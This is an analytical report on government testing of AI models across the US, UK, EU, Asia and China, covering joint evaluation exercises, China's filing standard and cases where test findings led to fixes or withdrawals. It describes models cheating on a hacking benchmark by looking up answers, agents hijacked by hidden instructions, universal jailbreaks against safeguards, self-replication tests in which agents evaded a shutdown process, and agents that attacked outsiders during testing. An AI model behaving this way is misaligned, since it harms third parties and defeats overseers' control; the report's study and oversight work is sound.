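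CAISI has also published findings that don't suit American companies. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American competitor and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models. According to NIST, when CAISI searched its Cybench records for cheating, it found that GPT-5 had looked up answers online three times and o3 once, while DeepSeek's models had never done so. CAISI probably wouldn't have published that result if it were only producing propaganda.

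So the measurements look sound, but politics has more influence on which models CAISI examines and how ministers describe the results. Claims that use a lag to defend a policy need particular care. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took V4 Pro's lag as evidence that American export controls on chips were working. The lag alone can't show that, because money, staff or copying from American models could also affect it.

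CAISI published findings on censorship for DeepSeek in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that December, as the AI Action Plan had asked, but its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had none. In an August 2026 letter released by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Khanna called this a critical gap and noted that a senior Chinese party editor had described AI as a tool for reaching foreign audiences directly.

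The omission counts against the view that CAISI exists mainly to discredit Chinese AI, since censorship was the easiest of its findings to use for that purpose. It also leaves users worse informed. Kimi K2 Thinking was far more censored in Chinese than in English, so a company that tried a newer model only in English could easily miss any censorship in Chinese.

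## Institutes in other countries and joint testing exercises

A government institute needs the developer's consent or a legal order to test a closed model before release. As far as is publicly known, only two government institutes, Britain's AISI and the American CAISI, regularly run such tests. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France also have institutes. The European Union's AI Office is the only one of these bodies with a legal power to demand access to models.

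### How the other institutes compare

| Body | Host | Main work | Distinctive piece of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | Guidance on evaluation and red-teaming | Repeated Singapore's Japanese-language tests on a different set-up |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Research and testing | Compared the safety of small and large versions of the same models |
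| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Testing and free testing software | Led tests of two models in ten languages |
| Canada | The federal innovation department | Funding research and writing guidance | Found that agents can look safer in Farsi because they are worse at the tasks |
| France | Several existing public bodies, working together as INESIA | Evaluation methods | Redesigned the instructions for an AI grader |
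| EU AI Office | European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act | Ran hacking tests alongside AISI and Australia |

None of the five national institutes can order a developer to hand over a model. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's institute a legal basis, but the science ministry enforces the Act's duties on developers. The institutes are also small. South Korea planned for about 30 staff when it opened its institute, and Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, roughly a tenth of AISI's average budget before the latest increase.

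The institutes in Singapore, South Korea, France, Japan and Canada do not appear to have published any tests of an unreleased frontier model. Singapore does the most hands-on testing, but on models that are already public. South Korea and France also run models themselves, while Japan and Canada mainly write guidance or support research. Australia and Kenya also belong to the institutes' international network. Australia has run its own tests, at first with help from Data61, part of the national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Kenya has written test tasks and judged answers in Swahili.

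### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. All of them have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control among these risks. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

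These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*:

- request information from a provider;
- request access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require the provider to reduce a risk;
- request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
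- fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request access to a model through its API or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may use this power only when a provider's documents haven't settled whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The power is therefore better suited to investigations than to routine testing before every launch.

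The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most of the leading developers have signed to show that they comply with the Act, covers routine outside testing. In addition to doing their own testing, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, unless they can show that a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code doesn't require the evaluator to be a government body, so a company can comply without giving AISI or the AI Office a model.

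### Whether the Office has used its power

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

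By 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. There was no public sign by then that the Office had compelled any company to submit a model for evaluation.

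The Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and says it will use its formal powers where these are not enough. This is a reasonable way to start, but the Office may also lack the people to do much else. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, about a third of the number of technical staff at AISI, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, but it cannot replace a team able to run a month of tests.

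It is also unclear how early the Office can step in. The agents in the recent incidents were undergoing tests when they attacked outsiders, and the Euronews report raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. According to the European Commission, a provider must report a model of the most advanced kind once it knows that it is building one, so the Office should learn about the model before customers do. If the lawyers who read the Act narrowly are right, however, the Office might not be able to insist on testing the model before it is on the European market.

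### The pilot: one model, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three public benchmarks. They knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy, but they wanted to find out whether their results would match.

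Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore at first got different scores when they tested the same model on a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 96.4, 94.8 and 89.9 per cent respectively. The teams shared their code and records and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

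On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 when tested by the American team, 77.5 by Singapore's and 73.3 by Britain's. The American team's score was higher because it had spent more time on its instructions and told the model to reason step by step, which the other teams had not done.

A nine-point gap between two countries' reports could therefore come entirely from differences in how they tested the model. This is a serious problem for governments that want to rely on each other's results, because a minister who saw only the British score would have thought the model noticeably weaker. Sharing the settings and full records takes little effort and would let a partner institute find most of these differences.

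### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the Network announced in February 2025. All the members except the United States appear in the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The other institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in their own languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

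Human judges found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model got which score. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English scores. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably.

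The exercise also tested whether an AI model could replace the human judges. It disagreed with them on 18.9 per cent of the answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful help anyway, and the AI judge had passed the answer because of the warning. These error rates are about as large as the differences between languages the exercise was trying to measure, so an institute that relied on the AI judge alone could easily have reported a false difference or missed a real one.

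Knowledge of local law also mattered. The Canadian institute, which judged the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt meant to test copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping the user would have been legal there.

### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part, again without the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on hacking.

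To test for fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two unnamed models, one closed and one open, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to send someone the user's money or data. A third kind could cause harm by accident, such as posting a list of tweets that included a password.

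*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the open one 23 per cent. These figures partly measure competence, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using its tools wrongly. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed in this way.

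In the Canadian institute's tests for leaks of sensitive information, the open model's safety score was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The institute concluded that the model was less able to follow the attacker's hidden instructions in Farsi, rather than safer, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. This is probably the most useful result of the exercise, because a good safety score in a smaller language may not carry over to the next model.

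AI judges did worse at evaluating agents than they had at evaluating conversations. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

For hacking, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on a set of 79 easier challenges, with ten attempts at each task. They varied one setting at a time to see which ones changed the score:

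| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Rewording the instructions | No significant effect |
| Raising the randomness of the model's answers | One model did clearly worse, the other hardly changed |
| Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no effect |
| Running ten attempts per task instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

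Seah and colleagues warn that the result for the token limit may not hold for more capable models. It did not hold for Mythos Preview, whose scores were still rising at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it nine months later. An institute that had adopted 2.5 million tokens as its standard would have badly underestimated the model's capabilities.

The teams also found faults in the tests themselves. Signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed connections, appeared in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions misnamed a file, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

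### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of all three exercises to establish what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU ran tests in the one on agents. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three exercises.

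Kenya's role grew from the language exercise, where it judged and analysed Swahili answers, to the agent exercise, where it also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues argue that such arrangements let a country take part without gaining the ability to run tests on its own. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

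This criticism is fair, but the Canadian case complicates it. Canada is rich and could surely have paid to run two open models, so it may have preferred to do the language work. Adan and colleagues accept that it is unclear from the documents whether either country chose its role. Their stronger evidence is that the scoring tools were least reliable for Swahili and two Indian languages, and that the people best placed to notice this had the least control over the tools.

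### From San Diego to Seoul

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after July 2025. The Network has since turned to writing down good practice. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

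The United States still takes part in the Network, but its interest is now mainly in methods and standards. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST announced in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. CAISI also tested Kimi K3 with AISI in July 2026, though outside the Network. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical review of AI governance, goes too far in calling the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing.

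The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and let software grade the answers. The members recommend that evaluators:

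- define what they want to measure before choosing a test;
- record every setting, including whether the safeguards were on;
- check an AI judge against human judgements on a sample of answers;
- read the transcripts of failed and odd runs;
- keep the questions for the final score separate from those they use to improve the model's performance.

The members suggest using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to improve the evaluation and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This stops evaluators from tuning their instructions to the questions they report on, but it makes the score from a small test less precise. A benchmark of 40 tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the score, and with ten tasks the standard error can be about 16 percentage points. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and add that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

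The document covers the easiest part of the work. It leaves out the areas where the institutes' own tests have most often gone wrong: agents, safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, how to build new tests and how to interpret results. Even its simpler advice is hard to follow consistently. The members recommend switching off internet access where a test doesn't need it, to prevent cheating, but the day after Australia published the document on 24 July, AISI's agents began attacking real people through an open internet connection.

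The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises shorter papers that some members wrote to fill gaps. Singapore wrote about testing whole products instead of bare models. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding dangerous details and test questions. France advised evaluators with little money to decide first which result would change a decision, and to start with light tests. The Network plans to cover agents next.

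### Dividing the work when few have access

Dividing the work makes sense for open-weight models because every member can download the same files. One can run the tests, others can judge the answers in their languages, and anyone who doubts a score can repeat the test. The joint exercises worked roughly this way, and the institutes found problems that any one of them would probably have missed alone.

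Joint testing works less well for an unreleased closed model. If only AISI and CAISI have access, the other institutes can't check their results, and the pilot showed how much the results of two careful teams can differ. The two institutes also may not test for the risks that worry the others. A British team with three weeks and a list of cyber and weapons tests has little reason to spend two days on jailbreaks in Korean, although Korean was one of the languages in which safeguards did worst.

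In the agent exercise, Kenya wrote the fraud tasks and Singapore ran them, which suggests that AISI could run tasks from Tokyo, Seoul or Nairobi on an unreleased model. Only AISI would need access to the model, but whoever wrote the tasks would need to see its answers, since AI judges are too unreliable in many languages. Developers would have to allow this in their access agreements and might object to more people seeing the output. A few hundred prompts per language would take little computing time. There is no published case of the Network doing this.

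Such an arrangement would still depend on the two institutes keeping their access. When the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI in September 2026, any partner relying on AISI would also have lost early information about them. A second source would reduce that risk, and the EU AI Office is the obvious candidate because its access doesn't depend entirely on goodwill. But the Office would have to be able to test models before release and share what it learned, and for now it has 36 evaluators and has not yet conducted a compulsory evaluation.

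## State testing of AI models in China

China requires companies to pass a state check before they offer many AI services to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest official count, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which run on models that had already completed the filing, had completed a simpler registration.

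The total of completed filings was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so about 50 services a month completed the filing in 2026, while AISI has tested about one model a month. Chinese officials can handle so many because they mainly check whether a service gives unacceptable answers, which takes much less work than testing whether a model can break into a network.

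### From assessment to filing number

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in July 2023. It applies to public services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. Foreign companies file too. According to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple completed the filing in November for its AI service on tablets and laptops.

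1. The company assesses its own service and writes a report. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, links this step to the security assessment in Article 17 of the Measures.
2. It files through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration. Generative services also need a separate algorithm filing with the central administration, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. That requirement began with recommendation algorithms in 2022, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, explain.
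3. Officials review the application, and the service completes its filing with the national administration.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

A company that only connects its app to an already filed model registers with the local office instead of filing, which spares small companies most of the work.

The national standard for these assessments is also meant as a reference for officials and outside laboratories, so a local office can repeat the company's tests. But neither the standard nor the administration's notice gives the number of questions local officials ask, or shows whether an office in Beijing tests as strictly as one in a smaller province. Beijing had over 200 filed models in January 2026, 30 per cent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

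The notice doesn't include approval times either, and outsiders can't work them out from the number of completed filings. The administration completed 133 filings in September and October, or about 67 a month. The average wait would be about three months if 200 applications were usually pending, but about one month if 70 were. To estimate the actual wait, outsiders would need the administration to publish the number of pending and refused applications.

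### The question sets and pass rates

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the national standard for the assessment and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but it supports the filing process, so a company that needs to file has good reason to follow it.

The company builds three sets of questions and updates them at least once a month. The largest has at least 2,000 questions for testing whether the model produces risky content. Another has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 it should answer. Testers then draw samples from these sets and from the training data.

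| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 1,000 questions marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

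An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subverting the state, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

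To pass, a model may refuse only one in twenty of the questions it should answer, which cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't train its model to refuse everything political, and the model has to discuss these subjects in terms that the authorities accept. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese standards, concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Many of the other listed harms, such as discrimination and leaks of personal data, would worry regulators anywhere.

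A sample of 1,000 questions measures the overall pass rate to within about two percentage points, but that rate can be high even if the model fails every question on one subject. The standard requires only 20 questions on endangering someone's physical or mental health, which would be 1 per cent of a set of 2,000. A model that answered all of them dangerously would lose about one percentage point and could still pass easily. The refusal test doesn't have to include this subject, because it only has to cover the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups.

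### Cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control

None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking, biological weapons or losing control of an AI system. A question about making a pathogen might count under terrorism or harm to health, but a model passes if it refuses to answer, even if it is capable of guiding a novice through the whole process. The filing therefore mostly tests safeguards. The standard includes an instruction for companies to look for backdoors in their models, but no capability evaluation of the kind that AISI or CAISI runs.

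In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also warned about malware and biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard based on that document omits the passage containing these warnings and does not explain why.

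The filing also covers services, which the standard defines as generating content for the public through an interactive or programmable interface. A company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download doesn't clearly fit that definition, and developers release many of the most capable Chinese models this way.

Another weakness is that the standard doesn't require a new state test after an important update. The company has to repeat its own assessment and keep the records.

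### The laboratories that test for frontier risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute that helped draft the 2024 requirements, tests for many of the risks missing from them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), published in July 2025, covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks the lab considered intolerable. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication or for deception and scheming.

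The laboratory's update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models available by 31 January 2026. It did not update the biological and chemical results. For hacking, it used 32 exercises based on real software flaws. In 17, the agent attacked one machine with a known flaw. Seven involved several machines, usually a mix of vulnerable and safe ones. Five required the agent to use one machine to reach the next. In the other three, a current firewall protected the target. Each model had five attempts at each exercise.

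| Model | Single flaw | Several machines | Chained attack | Firewall | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 13% | 33% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 37% | 7% | 33% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 35% | 26% | 13% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 35% | 26% | 7% | 0% | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 41% | 21% | 7% | 0% | 16.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35% | 5% | 0% | 33% | 15.3% |
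| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 24% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |

The firewall results need caution because Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table gives three models a third of the marks. If the text is right, Claude's total falls to about 27 per cent, GPT-5.2's to 21 and MiniMax's to 9, and the two American models would still lead.

No model completed the hardest exercise, an attack through two connected networks, and Liu and colleagues concluded that such attacks were beyond current AI. That conclusion was out of date by April, when AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over the institute's simulated company network. The results may differ partly because the Shanghai team stopped an agent after 80 steps on the simplest exercises and 150 on the others, probably a much tighter limit than AISI's.

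To test self-replication, the laboratory put an agent in charge of keeping an online service running while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. The models were older, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Many started new copies, but fewer worked out that they had to set up a separate deployment that the process couldn't reach. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 50 per cent of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 70 per cent and Qwen-2.5-72B in none. All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per model, so the difference between 50 and 70 per cent could easily be chance. Because the instructions told the agent to keep the service available by taking "appropriate measures", the test is better evidence of ability than of any tendency to escape.

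Other Chinese groups work on the same risks. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance produced its own frontier-risk test, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by staff of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, proposed a way to manage the risks of open models. Z.ai's involvement is encouraging because it is a leading developer whose open models may avoid the compulsory check.

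Less is public about the two bodies that look most like government testers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a research institute under the industry ministry. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, links existing universities and laboratories. Neither appears to have published tests of hacking, biological or loss-of-control risks as detailed as Shanghai's. In July 2026 Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models, but the concerns mentioned in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) are data leaks and hallucinations.

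The filing standard doesn't require a company to take any of these frontier-risk tests. A developer or an official may act on a poor result from Shanghai, but it doesn't automatically stop a launch.

### New standards and a promised law

China still had no national law dedicated to AI in November 2026, as Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, had promised in July to speed up work on one, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

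On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the agency, repeated the promise and added that China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Companies would have to disclose risks promptly and report safety incidents and software flaws. The agency would also support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision, and help them reduce compliance costs. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (Zhou, 2026) reports his remarks at length.

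A life-cycle standard could fill a large gap if it covered models during training and internal use, before there is a service to file. But Wang did not name any dangerous ability that companies would have to test for, or give a date. He spoke in more detail about jobs, deepfakes, privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots. According to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), he also said at the briefing that several AI security incidents had occurred around the world that year, and called for countries to develop safety standards together and share warnings about flaws.

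Three weeks later the market regulator said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) mostly describes standards for industrial uses or common technical foundations. China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for generative AI risks, such as deepfakes and models poisoned with corrupted data. So far the new official work extends existing concerns more than it adds tests for weapons or loss of control.

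### Speed, cost and what outsiders can check

The Chinese test is fairly cheap for a large company. For a text-only service, people have to check at least 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 refusals. At two minutes each, one person could finish in about 190 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Filtering all the training data costs far more, but developers already do some of it to improve their models. Long hacking tests are much more expensive and need scarce specialists. China has therefore shown that a government can put hundreds of services a year through a check, but not that it could do the same with tests for the gravest risks.

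Regulators also enforce the rules after launch. By July 2026, the first stage of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is several times the number of filed and registered services, though the figure doesn't show how many of the products had skipped filing.

Outsiders can read the standard and count the approved services, but the administration's notice includes no scores, test questions or assessment reports. This secrecy matters because the companies write their own questions. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax also helped draft the standard. Their engineers know what is practical, but the companies have an interest in a test they can pass. CSET questions how closely companies follow the rules as they rush to release new models, and notes that China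 has often delayed publishing the full text of its standards for months.

Foreign testers can check some of the results by questioning the finished models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers were more heavily censored in Chinese, as one would expect if developers prepare their models mainly for Chinese users and regulators. Outsiders have much more difficulty learning whether Chinese officials have privately tested a model for hacking or weapons capabilities before its release, or what they did with the result.

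## What test results have changed: fixes, delayed releases and publication

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to act on a finding, so a test leads to changes only if a developer or a minister chooses to respond. The known responses range from a repair made within a day to the withdrawal of two models. There is good evidence that government tests caused the repairs, but much weaker evidence that they caused the larger interventions.

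| Effect | Case | What the government had found | What the developer did | How this is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws repaired | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws | Fixed them within one business day | OpenAI's account |
| Flaws repaired | OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | More than a dozen weaknesses | Changed the product, its enforcement and its filters | OpenAI's account |
| Safeguard redesigned | Anthropic's filters, 2025 | A jailbreak that escaped detection | Restructured the safeguard | Anthropic's account |
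| Release narrowed | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos | Began with about 20 approved partners | OpenAI's announcement and unnamed sources |
| Models withdrawn | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A way round Fable 5's safeguards, found by Amazon | Disabled both models for everyone | Anthropic's statements |

### Repaired flaws and a redesigned safeguard

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

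CAISI's team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the full attack worked about half the time. A team that knew only conventional software security would probably have reported the flaws as harmless bugs. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took much longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI's testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again, with meetings about once a week. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock a wide range of forbidden answers. They reported a dozen or more weaknesses. OpenAI changed the product's configuration in response to some that let harmful material get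 in or out without triggering moderation. In response to others, it corrected how it enforced its policies or retrained its filters.

According to OpenAI, by the end of the testing AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and it set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but it would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready. Nobody can tell how many of these weaknesses criminals would have found, but a patient group that kept opening new accounts might have found some.

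Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. The two institutes found that hidden instructions could mislead early versions and that attackers could disguise harmful requests. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that single attack. This is probably the most valuable change in either account, because a redesign can also stop attacks nobody has tried yet.

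UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration but leaves the details to the two companies. The companies had little reason to mention flaws they hadn't fixed, and neither published the total number of findings, so outsiders can't calculate what share were fixed.

Fixing problems before launch also depends on early access. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, the institute missed the period when the company could still change the safeguards before release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out.

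### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

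The department used its powers over exports, and Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could apply even when a company's internal tools automatically sent a foreign employee's requests to the model. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, did not prevent the controls, because its limit on mandatory licensing covers only the voluntary review. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively creating a licensing regime that could eventually affect other companies.

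According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

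Anthropic then gave other models the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, Amazon's method gave attackers only what they could already get from other models, and withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm.

This account comes from a company defending its product, and most of the government's reasoning is not public. Officials could fairly say that they had just learned of a way past the safeguards on an exceptionally capable model and could not yet know how serious it was. That would justify an urgent investigation and perhaps a brief pause. It is harder to see why it justified an order immediately cutting off everyone's access, when Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence.

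The institutes had tested the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break them, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. This testing is not known to have prompted the directive, and Transformer reported that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on it.

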